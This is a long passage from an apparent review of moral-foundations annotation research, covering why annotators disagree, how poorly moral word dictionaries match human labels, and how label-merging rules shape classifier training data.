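Training can't settle how to label some sentences, such as this example from the MFTC coding guide: "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible." Hoover and colleagues point out that a secular liberal who wrote this might be worried about women's reproductive rights, which would make it a complaint about fairness. A conservative Christian might be condemning abortion itself, perhaps as a violation of purity. Annotators can agree that the sentence is moral but can't choose the foundation without knowing more about the writer.

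Johnson and Goldwasser's annotators knew the politician's party, but the MFTC annotators usually had to rely on the explicit wording. In this example, the only moral word is "reprehensible", which fits any foundation. The MFTC has no label for text that is moral but expresses no particular foundation, so an annotator has to guess a foundation or label the sentence nonmoral. An annotator using the Reddit guide could choose "thin morality" instead, which would remove at least this source of disagreement.

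Explicit wording can also mislead. The guide gives the example of someone who says they are going to "murder" a dog because it is so cute. Read literally, this is about harm, but anyone who knows the idiom sees affection. Hoover and colleagues therefore ask annotators to avoid both extremes, and admit that no one can do this perfectly.

Weber and colleagues tested whether features of the text predict disagreement, using a regression on almost 10,000 pairs of annotators from their first four studies. A regression estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others constant. The strongest predictor was lexical diversity, the number of different words in an article divided by its total words. Pairs agreed less on articles with a more varied vocabulary, which the researchers took to be harder to read. The next strongest predictor was confidence. Pairs who felt surer of their labels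 agreed more, so annotators have some idea of when they are guessing.

Articles with many care, fairness, loyalty or authority words from the original MFD were apparently no easier to classify than articles with few.

Weber and colleagues also found that annotators agreed about as much on single people and organisations as on whole articles. Among the honours students, kappa was 0.21 for people and organisations and 0.20 for whole articles. In the other groups, it was slightly lower for people and organisations. The comparison bears on whether a whole article is too much to label at once. A report on a strike might describe a minister who breaks a promise and a union that looks after its members, and annotators could disagree about which matters more. If this were the main difficulty, they should agree better about the minister alone.

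Short passages can leave out the context annotators need. Becker and colleagues examined passages that language models had labelled as moralising and most annotators had not. They found that nobody could have judged some of them without the surrounding text, and they thought either answer was reasonable for others.

### Overlapping categories

Annotators can understand a text the same way and still label it differently. For example, two annotators might read an invented tweet praising a soldier who "followed every order and never let his country down" and both see a lot of authority in it and a little loyalty. One labels only the authority (AP), while the other labels both (AP, LP). They disagree only about how strong a signal must be to deserve a label, and the guide's advice to be somewhat conservative leaves that threshold undefined.

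Overlap would also explain why Hoover and colleagues' annotators agreed less on which foundation was dominant than on which were present. Two annotators who think authority and loyalty are equally strong in a tweet will agree completely if they can mark both, but will disagree half the time if each has to pick one and does so at random.

The news studies allow a rough test of this explanation. Weber and colleagues recalculated alpha, this time counting a match if either of an annotator's two chosen foundations matched the other person's. If most pairs had chosen the same two foundations but ranked them differently, alpha should have risen sharply. For the honours students, it rose only from 0.14 to 0.18. Ranking therefore explains little of the disagreement in those articles, which was mostly about which foundations were present.

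Weber and colleagues also show how two of the honours students classified 126 articles. The students chose the same main foundation for 53 of them. One student labelled 25 articles as authority, but the other chose authority for only 4 of these, fairness for 9 and care for 7. Such disagreement is understandable in political news, where a story about police using force can be about legitimate power, unequal treatment or injury, and is often about all three. Purity was rare, and the students never agreed on it. One chose it for six articles and the other for a different one.

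Whether a better guide would help depends on why the foundations overlap. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that researchers should remove disagreement caused by unclear guidelines, which it treats as noise, and keep disagreement inherent in the task, which it treats as signal. Disagreement about moral foundations doesn't fit neatly into either category. If a new rule in the MFTC guide assigned every betrayal to loyalty alone, annotators would agree more, but the label for a general who betrays his office would no longer show that he also violated authority.

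### Is quick highlighting more reliable?

Weber and colleagues concluded from their first four studies that the task caused the disagreement. They argued that moral intuitions are fast and mostly unconscious, so asking people to deliberate over an article's main foundation is unlikely to produce agreement. In the last two studies, they instead asked annotators to highlight passages for one assigned foundation, the task used to build the eMFD.

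Study 5 had 227 students and 20 articles, and study 6 had the 557 online workers whose highlights went into the eMFD.

Kappa doesn't suit highlights of any length, so the researchers devised another measure:

1. A program turns each highlight into a vector that records its words, giving more weight to the less common ones.
2. It compares the highlight with the others in the same article, using cosine similarity, and averages the results for each of the five foundations.
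3. If a care annotator's highlight is most similar, on average, to the care highlights, the program counts a match. If it is more similar to the highlights for another foundation, it counts a miss.

With five foundations, random highlights should match about 20% of the time. In study 5, the students' highlights matched 23–35% of the time, depending on the foundation and on whether the students had learned about one foundation or all five. Those who had learned all five did slightly better on most foundations. In study 6, the figures were 22–25% for four foundations and 31% for purity, though the researchers say their method inflated the purity figure.

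Weber and colleagues also simulated annotators who highlighted passages at random. In both studies, the real annotators distinguished the foundations significantly better than the simulated ones. The researchers call the agreement acceptable and recommend quick highlighting by a large crowd over slow classification by a trained team.

The results support the claim that the highlights aren't random, but not that they are more reliable than the earlier labels. With more than 12,000 highlights in study 5, even a small difference from chance can be highly significant. To get a rough comparison with kappa, we can rescale the matches so that 20% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1:

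$$\frac{0.35 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20} \approx 0.19$$

After rescaling, the highlighting results in the two studies range from about 0.03 to about 0.19, while the kappas for slow coding ranged from 0.09 to 0.21. The rescaled figures aren't true kappas, because they measure whether highlights for different foundations, such as care and fairness, use different words. Two people can highlight different passages and still score a match. But the figures give no reason to think that highlighting did better than slow coding.

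Highlighting also had advantages unrelated to speed. The researchers chose the foundation, so annotators didn't have to make the decision that had caused most of the disagreement. They also picked the 20 articles in study 5 because earlier annotators had agreed relatively well on them. A fair test of speed would have one group work quickly and another slowly, using the same articles, question and measure of agreement.

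### The annotators' politics and values

Liberals tend to give the most weight to the care and fairness foundations, while conservatives tend to give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity. This difference probably has some effect on what people notice in a political tweet, but there is little direct evidence on this.

The annotators for the two largest corpora were politically similar. Of the 13 MFTC annotators, ten placed themselves on the liberal side (two of them "very liberal"), one in the middle and two on the conservative side. On a questionnaire that scores the importance of each foundation from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for care and 3.55 for fairness, but only 1.96 for authority, 1.86 for loyalty and 1.46 for purity. Trager and colleagues found that the MFRC annotators also leaned liberal in their politics and moral values, and came from wealthier families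 than the average American.

Annotators in the MFTC agreed least on authority, loyalty and purity, which were also the foundations they valued least. Perhaps people are better at recognising concerns they share. But these labels are also rarer and may be harder to define, and a pattern across five foundations can't separate these explanations. If a team of conservative annotators labelled the same tweets and agreed well on purity, the explanation from shared values would look much stronger.

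Hoover and colleagues think that ideology could substantially influence moral labels. They had not yet analysed this effect themselves, but they published the annotators' questionnaire results so that others could. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (MFTC) isn't well suited to such an analysis because only two of its annotators were conservative. If one of them used the purity label unusually often, nobody could tell whether this came from his politics or a personal habit.

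The regression by Weber and colleagues appears to be the only direct test of whether annotators with similar politics agree more about moral foundations. They measured politics with a questionnaire about what kind of society works best (for example, one that forgives people who break rules or one that punishes them) and with a scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. Annotators who were similar on either measure agreed slightly more.

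The effects were small. The standardised coefficient for the questionnaire was 0.118, so the model predicts agreement 0.118 standard deviations higher when a pair's answers are one standard deviation more similar. In the largest group, where kappa had a standard deviation of 0.24, this is an increase of about 0.03. The coefficients for the liberal–conservative scale and for similar views on the importance of fairness were both only 0.031. Similar views on the other foundations made no significant difference.

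Together, all the predictors, including text difficulty and confidence, explained 5.6% of the variation in agreement. The rest isn't necessarily error. Students in the largest group labelled only about eight articles each, so any one pair's agreement score depends heavily on chance. Each person also appears in many pairs, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

This test also doesn't show whether conservatives and liberals choose different labels, which is the most important question for the labels. Two liberals might agree slightly more often than a liberal and a conservative without either group applying the purity label more often. Hopp and colleagues tested whether their workers' leftward lean affected the highlights and found no significant effect.

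Recruiting annotators of different ages and genders may not produce a mix of moral views. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of opinions about "cancelling" public figures, gave its annotators a moral foundations questionnaire and found that people of the same gender or generation varied widely in their answers. The study didn't ask them to label texts with moral foundations, so it can't show whether their moral views would have affected those labels.

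Indirect evidence suggests that some disagreement is systematic. Ren and colleagues found that classifiers improve most on authority and purity when they learn each annotator's labels separately, which suggests that annotators have stable habits in using those labels. But these habits could come from how annotators read the coding guide rather than from their moral views. On present evidence, politics has a small effect on agreement about news articles, and its effect on the labels themselves is mostly unknown.

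### Should annotators learn to agree?

Hoover and colleagues limited their efforts to increase agreement, partly out of respect for the annotators' opinions. They also argue that moral labels have no objective standard of correctness, and that consensus within some group is the closest substitute. If trained annotators can't agree that a kind of text expresses a foundation, the connection between the text and the foundation may be weak, may hold only in some circumstances, or may not exist. Training annotators until they agree doesn't strengthen that connection and hides the evidence that it was weak.

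Johnson and Goldwasser's rule counts prayers as purity, so a researcher who saw only their high kappa might conclude that politicians respond to shootings with appeals to purity. If the annotators had disagreed, the researcher would have had a warning that "thoughts and prayers" is only loosely connected to purity.

Weber and colleagues suspect the same thing has happened in much of the earlier research. They list studies of news, sermons and television programmes that mostly report reliabilities between 0.73 and 1.00, far above their own. In a typical study of television, annotators trained together for two or three months and discussed examples aloud. Weber and colleagues think such annotators adapt to one another, and perhaps to what the researchers expect. They quote Krippendorff's description of teams that keep revising the instructions and testing reliability until it meets the requirement.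 A team that works this way will report good agreement whether or not outsiders would read the texts as its members do. But Weber and colleagues studied political news, which they consider especially hard, and some of the difference may be because cartoons and dramas have clearer morals.

A strong objection to leaving disagreement alone is that low agreement is evidence of a weak connection only if the annotators understood the task and paid attention, since confused or careless annotators would produce the same low kappa. Without some standard of reliability, researchers can treat any mistake as a difference in perspective.

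Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) give an example of a clearly legitimate disagreement in *Will Annotators Disagree?* One argument for a multi-party system is that it would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator linked this argument to universalism, perhaps because more parties give more people an equal chance. Another linked it to achievement and personal security, perhaps because such a system solves problems better. (These labels come from Schwartz's theory of basic values, not from Moral Foundations Theory.) But Homayounirad and colleagues count an argument as subjective whenever at least one annotator chooses a different set of values from the others, even if that annotator just clicked on the wrong value.

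Researchers could also measure reliability by asking annotators to label some of the same texts again a month later. Someone who labels prayer as purity both times has a stable reading, even if nobody else shares it. A changed label isn't always a mistake, though, since Weber and colleagues expect a person's moral intuitions to vary from one occasion to the next. Asking annotators to highlight the words behind each label, as MFTCXplain did, also makes it easier to tell an unusual reading from a slip.

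Researchers can also let annotators discuss their disagreements and still keep the evidence that Hoover and colleagues want to protect, if they publish the labels from before and after the discussion. If an annotator withdraws a label as soon as someone points out the relevant line in the guide, it was probably a misunderstanding. If she still defends it after hearing the other side, that is better evidence that the text supports two readings.

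## Do word counts find the moral content that readers find?

Moral dictionaries match readers' labels poorly for single tweets and short political texts. They may still be useful for comparing groups by their averages over many texts, but only if their errors are similar in all the groups.

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. A dictionary can be perfectly consistent without being valid, since a program that counts harm words gives a text the same score every time, whether or not readers see anything moral in it. Researchers can test a dictionary by comparing its scores with readers' labels, with other dictionaries' scores, or with outcomes that moral language should predict. Comparison with readers' labels is the most direct test, and dictionary scores have matched those labels poorly.

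### How word counts go wrong

Idioms are a problem for word counts. Any dictionary that lists "murder" under harm will match the affectionate message "MURDER THAT DOG" in the MFTC coding guide. Hoover and colleagues contrast it with a message saying that a hated man deserves to be murdered, which would get the same match.

Negation causes similar errors, which is why "Do not kill" and "Kill them all" get the same score.

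Many words have several senses. The original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) counts "position" towards authority, which fits when the word means a rank, but it can also mean an opinion or a place. Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues (2025) found in *Moral reckoning* that this word helped give Germany's Green party a misleadingly high authority score.

A word can also name a topic without expressing a moral judgement. The MFD lists "sickness" as a purity word, so promises of better sick pay for artists raised the purity scores of some German manifestos.

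Finally, writers can make moral claims without using any listed words. Rehbein and colleagues' annotators read the Left party's demand for "barrier-free accessibility" as an appeal to equality, but no dictionary counted it towards fairness.

The first four problems produce false matches and the last produces misses. Adding words to a dictionary reduces misses, but each new word can also produce false matches.

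### A test on German party manifestos

Rehbein and colleagues compared five dictionaries with human annotators. They extracted what the six parties in the German parliament wrote about migration, culture and the media in their 2021 election manifestos. This gave them 18 texts totalling about 17,900 words.

Two master's students in linguistics read every text and highlighted the values, goals and acts that the party presented as right or wrong, regardless of whether they agreed. They separated abstract values, such as "freedom", from concrete acts and goals, such as "save the planet and the people". A program then grouped similar passages, and four trained coders gave each passage up to two labels. They chose from the revised list of six foundations plus liberty, with further options for passages that were moral in a general way or had no moral content.

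The two students highlighted exactly the same words for 45–48% of their passages, but 75–80% of the passages one student highlighted shared at least one word with a passage the other highlighted. They usually saw moral content in the same places but disagreed about where it began and ended.

For the foundation labels, the four coders had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.58 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, both calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets of labels. At least two coders agreed on a label for 99.5% of the passages, at least three for 79.7%, and all four for 50.6%. Rehbein and colleagues call this substantial agreement. The 99.5% figure is weak evidence of agreement, because at least two of four people choosing at random among the nine options would match 54% of the time. The 50.6% figure is much stronger evidence, because all four would match at random in only about one in 700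 passages. Still, the alpha is below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667, and the coders saw similar passages side by side, which probably made their labels more consistent.

Rehbein and colleagues argue that standard agreement measures don't suit morality, because moral meaning is often spread over a phrase and annotators can mark different parts of it. For example, the far-right party AfD demanded strict punishment for false statements in asylum procedures. One student annotator marked the whole demand as a moral goal, while the other marked only the false statements, as an immoral act. These readings are compatible, but they count as opposite judgements when their labels are compared.

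This is a good reason not to rely on exact matches between highlighted passages. It is a weaker objection to kappa for whole tweets, where annotators don't choose which words to label. It is also weaker for the second stage of this study, where all four coders labelled the same passages and disagreed about the foundations themselves.

The researchers gave each of the 18 texts a score for each foundation to compare the dictionaries with the annotators. They tested the original MFD, MFD 2.0, the eMFD, and the German and English versions of the Multilingual Moral Political Dictionary (mMPD), which is adapted to political texts. They machine-translated the manifestos for the English dictionaries and merged equality and proportionality back into fairness, because none of the dictionaries separates them.

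The two students' scores correlated strongly with each other, at 0.79 to 0.98 depending on the foundation. No dictionary correlated significantly with the students' scores on all four foundations that the comparison covered:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| One student with the other | Significant for care, fairness, loyalty and authority |
| English mMPD with the students | Significant for every foundation except authority |
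| German mMPD with the students | Weakly significant for two foundations |
| Original MFD with MFD 2.0 | Significant only for fairness and loyalty |
| German mMPD with English mMPD | Significant for all four, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.81 |

The comparison with readers leaves out purity because the annotators found no appeals to it in the manifestos. The dictionaries still flagged some text as purity, because of words such as "sickness", "preserve" and "exploited".

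The results also depended on the scoring method. Those above come from dividing the number of matches for a foundation by the length of the text. When the researchers instead divided by the number of matches for all foundations, hardly any of the dictionaries correlated significantly with the annotators or with one another. For example, if two 1,000-word texts each contain 10 authority words, but one has 10 other moral words and the other has 90, both score 1% for authority by the first method, but they score 50% and 10% by the second.

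Rehbein and colleagues' statistics alone don't justify their conclusion that dictionaries are not a valid way to study morality in text. With 18 texts, a correlation must reach about 0.47 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would miss a true correlation of 0.4 more often than not. Some of the texts are also very short. The Greens wrote only 223 words about the media, so a single extra match would raise their score by almost half a percentage point. The English mMPD did fairly well, which suggests that choosing words for a particular kind of text helps.

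Disagreement between the students is unlikely to explain the dictionaries' poor results. If the students' scores correlate at 0.79, a dictionary that captured everything they had in common should correlate with each student at about $\sqrt{0.79} \approx 0.89$. The true maximum may be somewhat lower, because both students' scores seem to use the same foundation labels from the four coders, and errors in those labels would inflate the correlation between the students.

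The individual passages are stronger evidence against the dictionaries. The Left and the Greens appealed to care most often on migration, with demands such as "the right to family reunification", but the dictionaries found few of these appeals. They found "fighting the causes of flight" partly because "fighting" is a harm word. Annotators gave the AfD the highest loyalty scores on culture and migration, but "preserving Germany's cultural identity" added nothing to its dictionary scores for loyalty.

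Most of the moral passages were about concrete acts and goals. Rehbein and colleagues say that abstract values such as freedom and justice, which dictionaries find most easily, made up roughly 20% of the moral passages. Their published counts of positive values are 19% of all passages for one student and 8% for the other. In either case, a dictionary that recognised every abstract value would still miss most of what readers found.

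### Predicting the MFTC labels

The largest comparison with annotators comes from the baseline results that Hoover and colleagues published with the MFTC in 2020. They counted each tweet's dictionary words and trained a classifier to predict the annotators' majority label from the counts, rather than treating a dictionary match as a prediction. This let the classifier learn which counts were informative. They did the same with similarity scores from distributed dictionary representation (DDR), and also trained a neural network that read the tweets' words in order.

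The table gives the F1 for each method on the whole corpus, with virtue and vice combined.

| Label | Original MFD | MFD 2.0 | DDR | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or nonmoral | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Care | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Fairness | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Loyalty | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Authority | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Purity | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

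The neural network was best on every label. MFD 2.0 did much better than the original on fairness, but its longer list made little difference for loyalty, authority or purity.

The original MFD's F1 of 0.61 for recognising moral tweets is worse than it looks. Annotators judged about 47% of the tweets nonmoral by majority vote. If the other 53% all count as moral, a program that called every tweet moral would have an F1 of 0.69, higher than either dictionary. The moral share may be smaller, since some of those tweets may have had no majority for any foundation, but the program would still match the original MFD if only 44% of the tweets were moral. The dictionaries did beat this kind of baseline on purity. At most about 9% of tweets carry a purity or degradation label, so labelling every tweet as purity would give an F1 of no more than 0.16.

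Every method would probably have had lower F1 scores on a random sample, which would have contained fewer moral tweets than the MFTC.

To test the eMFD, Duan and colleagues showed online workers pairs of tweets about COVID-19 and asked which expressed a given virtue or vice more strongly. Nearly 3,500 workers took part after passing a test on the concept. The researchers used their choices to rank 2,000 tweets for each foundation, then compared the result with the eMFD's ranking of the same tweets. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and gives more weight to the top of the list.

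With 80% of the weight on the top 200 tweets, the eMFD's overlap with the workers' ranking was 0.12 for care. Two random orderings of the 2,000 tweets would overlap about as much if the calculation covered the full lists. Duan and colleagues' own tool, which extends the eMFD with word embeddings, reached 0.16. Across a range of settings, it did better than the eMFD on care, loyalty and authority, but not significantly better on fairness or purity.

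This was a hard test for the eMFD, whose makers had warned against using it on very short texts. Duan and colleagues had also chosen 1,600 of each set of 2,000 tweets for their high eMFD scores. The comparison therefore depended largely on how the eMFD ranked tweets it had already scored as strongly moral, and ranking those is harder than distinguishing them from ordinary tweets.

### Sermons and partisan news

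A dictionary can also gain support by detecting a difference that researchers have independent reason to expect. In the first three studies of *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), Graham, Haidt and Nosek found that liberals favoured care and fairness in their moral judgements, while conservatives endorsed all five foundations more equally. If the same difference exists in language, liberal and conservative texts should contain different moral words.

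For the fourth study, the researchers applied the original MFD to sermons (103 of them, according to the psychology news site PsyPost, 2010). They also had people read the passages containing dictionary words and rate them in context, without knowing which churches they came from. According to Rehbein and colleagues, the results fit the hypothesis, with more care and fairness in the liberal sermons and more loyalty, authority and purity in the conservative ones.

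The human check makes this study stronger than most later uses of the MFD. Readers could tell when a preacher mentioned obedience in order to reject it. Because they saw only passages with dictionary words, they could catch false matches but not moral appeals that the dictionary had missed.

The researchers chose sermons partly because the MFD had failed to detect distinctive moral content in speeches from the Republican and Democratic conventions. Sermons explicitly discuss how to live a moral life, so moral words are more likely to be used in their moral sense. Rehbein and colleagues complain that later researchers mostly ignored this and treated the MFD as valid for any kind of text.

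*Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages?* (Frimer, 2019) reports two replications and six extensions of the sermon study. Citing this work, Wang and Inbar report that the links between ideology and moral language were inconsistent and depended on the dictionary. They add that counts of uncommon words can change a lot when researchers add a few words to the dictionary or remove them. The topic may also matter, because liberals could use more moral language than conservatives about one issue and less about another.

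If two dictionaries meant to measure the same foundations produce different results about liberals and conservatives, at least one of them is measuring something else. The groups might still differ, but a study that uses only one dictionary can't establish that.

The eMFD paper uses a similar comparison to defend its dictionary. In nearly 2,000 news articles that the annotators hadn't seen, Breitbart scored higher on loyalty and authority, *The Huffington Post* scored higher on care and fairness, and *The New York Times* was more balanced. The older dictionaries showed similar patterns, but less clearly.

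These results fit the theory, but the outlets also choose different stories. If Breitbart published more articles about police and borders, it could score higher on authority even if its reporters appealed to authority no more often than other outlets' reporters. A better test would compare how the outlets covered the same events and have readers label the articles without knowing the source.

### Article topics and share counts

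The eMFD paper also tested whether the dictionary's scores rose when articles covered morally relevant topics. Care scores correlated at 0.36 with the topic of killing, 0.28 with wounding and 0.26 with terror. Fairness scores correlated at 0.33 with legislation, and purity scores at 0.20 with religion.

The older dictionaries did at least as well on some of these topics. Their counts of harm words correlated at 0.37 with killing and about 0.40 with wounding. The eMFD's makers see its lower correlation for wounding as an advantage because they consider killing more morally serious. But an article about wounding might contain as strong a moral appeal as one about killing, and only readers could settle which dictionary was right.

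The topic labels came from the GDELT Project, which finds topics largely by looking for keywords. An article that uses "killed" several times could therefore get both the topic label and a high care score from the same word. The correlation would then show only that two word-based methods match on the article's subject, not that the article condemns the killing or that readers would find any moral claim in it.

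The last test was how well the dictionaries predicted Facebook shares. Moral language tends to increase sharing, so a dictionary that measures it better should predict share counts better. The eMFD's scores explained only 2.9% of the variation in share counts among 1,607 articles, compared with 0.8% for the original MFD and 0.7% for MFD 2.0. These figures are adjusted for the number of predictors and exclude articles with no shares and the most-shared tenth.

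Purity was an especially strong predictor of sharing. The eMFD's developers found that its high-scoring purity words were about sexual violence, racism and exploitation, and they suggest that articles on these subjects provoke moral outrage. People might also share such articles because the events are shocking or involve someone famous. A dictionary that measured shocking subjects rather than purity could predict sharing just as well.

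Duan and colleagues offer similar evidence for their own tool. In a sample of almost 2.3 million tweets, a statistical model predicted retweets better when it used the tool's scores as well as the eMFD's. With that many tweets, even very small improvements are statistically significant. The scores may contain useful information about retweeting, but we can't tell from this test whether that information is moral.

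The same question applies to studies with hand-coded labels. Wang and Liu hand-coded tweets with the hashtag #HongKongPoliceBrutality to find out which moral frames made tweets spread. They found that care framing went with more retweets, while fairness and authority framing went with fewer. *Reflections on extracting moral foundations from media content* (2021), an invited commentary on their approach and procedures, calls the study important and treats valid measurement of moral content as a critical step towards understanding how moral frames interact with events.

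Police violence can fit several foundations. If coders put most tweets about beatings under care, and those tweets spread quickly because they include shocking videos, care framing will appear to make tweets spread. Coders with a different rule might reach a different conclusion from the same retweet counts. Replacing a dictionary with human coders removes the errors caused by idioms and negation, but the study still needs evidence that other readers would choose the same labels.

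### Comparing language with questionnaires

Researchers could also check a dictionary against a moral questionnaire, which asks people directly how much they agree with statements about each foundation. They have tested whether the questionnaire's results are stable when people retake it. If the dictionary measures moral values, we might expect people who score high on loyalty in the questionnaire to use more loyalty words.

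The 2009 research links moral judgements to word use only at the group level. Liberals and conservatives differed in their judgements, and preachers from liberal and conservative churches differed in their language, but the people who made the judgements hadn't written the sermons. Both differences could exist even if, within each group, people's questionnaire scores were unrelated to the words they used.

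Comparing the same people's answers and writing would be more informative, but it would test whether language reveals its author's values, not whether a dictionary finds what readers find. Rehbein and colleagues give the example of a German conservative who told parliament that the Greens had already called for "fair digital markets" a year earlier. A dictionary counts "fair", and a reader may correctly recognise an appeal to fairness, but the appeal belongs to the Greens. The score could therefore match the reader's label without indicating anything about the speaker's own values.

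Conversely, suppose religious people score high on purity in the questionnaire and often write "church" when making plans for Sunday. The word would help predict their scores, even though readers would find no moral claim in the plans.

### When a dictionary may still be useful

Dictionaries have a better chance when researchers compare averages over many texts, because some of the errors cancel out. Suppose a dictionary flags a share $s$ of the texts that express care, and a share $f$ of the texts that don't. If the true share of care texts is $m$, the dictionary will flag

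$$q = s\,m + f\,(1-m)$$

A dictionary might find only 30% of the texts that express care and wrongly flag 10% of the others. If 40% of the texts in one group express care, the dictionary flags 18% of that group. If 20% express care in a second group, it flags 14%. The dictionary underestimates the difference between the groups but ranks them correctly, and with enough texts the ranking will be reliable.

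Now suppose the second group writes more about hospitals, so that the dictionary wrongly flags 20% of its other texts. It then flags 22% of that group overall, which reverses the ranking. Collecting a million more texts would make the estimates more precise, but the ranking would still be wrong. The same error can occur when researchers compare outlets, parties or periods that discuss different subjects.

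A researcher can check for this by having people label a random sample from each group and estimating $s$ and $f$ separately. The true share is then

$$m = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

For the second group this gives $(0.22-0.20)/(0.30-0.20) = 0.20$, which is correct. But when the dictionary barely distinguishes care texts from others, small errors change the estimate a lot. If the sample had given $f = 0.19$ instead of 0.20, the estimate would have been 0.27. The correction also requires labels that annotators can agree on, so it works less well for purity than for care.

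Dictionaries also help researchers find texts worth labelling. If only 2% of comments are about purity, searching for purity words first can save annotators a lot of reading, though the labelled sample will then underrepresent appeals that use other words. Because a dictionary's word list is visible, researchers can also trace a surprising result to particular words, as Rehbein and colleagues did with the Greens' authority score. Researchers who rely on dictionary scores should at least repeat the analysis with a second dictionary and another way of scoring, and read some of the passages behind the result.

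## What happens when disagreeing labels are merged for training?

A classifier trained on human labels can avoid many of the mistakes of dictionary-based labelling, but most training methods need one label per text, and annotators often disagree. Researchers therefore merge the annotators' labels into one, a step called aggregation. Some merging rules produce three times as many tweets labelled "authority" as others do from the same annotations, so the choice of rule affects what the classifier learns to recognise.

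### Three merging rules

Suppose two of four annotators mark a tweet as purity. Under a strict majority rule, the tweet doesn't get the label, because two votes are not more than half. In the MFTC it does, because Hoover and colleagues require only half. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, which introduces the classifier Mformer, gives a tweet or Reddit comment the label if even one annotator chose it.

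Strict majority and "at least half" rules differ only on ties, which require an even number of annotators. In the five MFTC topics with more than a hundred virtue and vice labels from even-numbered groups of annotators, 52% to 70% of those labels were ties. Most election tweets have four annotators, and Hoover and colleagues' counts imply that about 1,800 of the 3,382 virtue and vice labels on the election tweets were ties. A strict majority rule would therefore delete more than half of these labels, but none from the Hurricane Sandy tweets, which all have three annotators. A comparison of moral language between the two topics thus depends partly on how many annotators labeled each tweet.

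The one-vote rule makes a larger difference. In Mformer's training data, which uses this rule, 33.4% of tweets are labeled authority or subversion. The at-least-half rule gives no more than about 9% to 11%, depending on how one corrects the doubtful Hurricane Sandy counts. Among Reddit comments, 9.8% are labeled purity under the one-vote rule, compared with 2% in the MFRC's own counts.

A single annotator's habit can produce many of these extra labels. Under the one-vote rule, nearly a third of the hate-speech tweets would count as examples of authority, instead of 29 tweets, because one annotator seems to have used that label freely.

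The merging rule can also affect how good a model looks. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, describe a study that used strict majority labels and concluded that language models were better than people at recognising moral values. Another study used one-vote labels and found that the models missed more moral content than expected. The studies may have differed in other ways, but the merging rules alone would push the results in these directions, because a model that finds every text marked by two annotators can still miss many of those marked by only one.

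### A worked example

Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments truly express purity. Each of three annotators catches 60% of the purity comments and wrongly marks 4% of the other 950, and their mistakes are independent. Each annotator then marks 68 comments, 30 correctly and 38 wrongly. The kappa between any two annotators is about 0.24, which is typical of the MFTC.

The probability that at least two of the three mark a true purity comment is

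$$3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 + 0.6^3 = 0.648$$

A two-vote rule therefore finds about 32 of the 50. Two people seldom make the same mistake by chance, so the rule wrongly marks only about 4 of the other 950 comments. The one-vote rule finds about 47 of the 50, but it wrongly marks about 110 of the others because one person's mistake is enough.

| Votes needed | Comments marked, per 1,000 | Marks that are correct | Purity comments found |
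|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 156 | 30% | 94% |
| 2 of 3 | 37 | 88% | 65% |
| 2 of 4 | 50 | 83% | 82% |
| 3 of 4 | 24 | 99% | 48% |
| 1 of 5 | 225 | 22% | 99% |

If one vote is enough to assign a label, extra annotators add more wrong labels than right ones. The base rate also depends on the number of annotators. Most Black Lives Matter tweets in the MFTC have five annotators and most All Lives Matter tweets have three, so more of the first group would be labeled as moral even if both groups had the same amount of moral content.

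The error rates in the example are plausible. For the MFTC and MFRC, Skorski and Landowska estimate that the average annotator misses a foundation in 41% to 59% of the texts that express it and wrongly marks it in 4% to 13% of the others. Like the example, their estimates assume that each text has a true answer and that annotators make mistakes independently.

### Are there true answers and independent mistakes?

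Hoover and colleagues dispute the first assumption because they consider the ground truth about moral sentiment subjective by definition. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares ethical judgements by people and language models, takes a similarly cautious approach. It uses the majority label as a practical reference point, not as moral truth, and leaves out items with no usable majority.

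If there is no true answer, it makes no sense to say that 88% of the merged labels are correct. The labels still record what most of this small group of annotators chose. A classifier can learn to predict that choice, and its F1 then measures how well it does so.

The second assumption is doubtful even if true answers exist. For example, the MFTC annotators discussed their disagreements early on, which could have spread one person's habit to everyone. In *Quantifying Annotator Reliability in Moral Classification of Texts*, Ren objects that majority voting treats annotators as independent and equally reliable, although their reliability and biases vary by person and topic.

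Shared mistakes can make merged labels much worse while raising measured agreement. Suppose the three annotators each still wrongly mark 38 comments, but these are now the same 38, perhaps because all three treat offers of prayer as purity. The two-vote rule then marks about 70 comments, and the share marked correctly falls from 88% to 46%, while kappa rises from 0.24 to 0.81.

### How random and shared mistakes affect training

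Let $\eta$ be the probability that a text with certain wording truly expresses purity. Suppose the merged labels catch a share $r$ of true cases and wrongly mark a share $f$ of the others, whatever the wording. The share of texts with that wording that get the purity label is

$$q = r\eta + f(1-\eta) = f + (r-f)\eta$$

With enough examples, a good classifier's estimates will approach $q$. If $r$ is greater than $f$, a text that is more likely to express purity gets a higher estimate. Random mistakes therefore don't change the ranking of texts, though they increase the number of examples needed to learn it.

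Merged labels can still put the cut-off in the wrong place. With the two-vote labels from the example, a text that has an even chance of expressing purity gets an estimate of only 0.33. A classifier that marks texts above 0.5 would therefore mark only those with a true probability of at least 0.77. With the one-vote labels, the same cut-off corresponds to a true probability of 0.47, which is nearly right even though 70% of the purity labels are wrong. In either case, a researcher could correct the cut-off with a small set of trustworthy labels.

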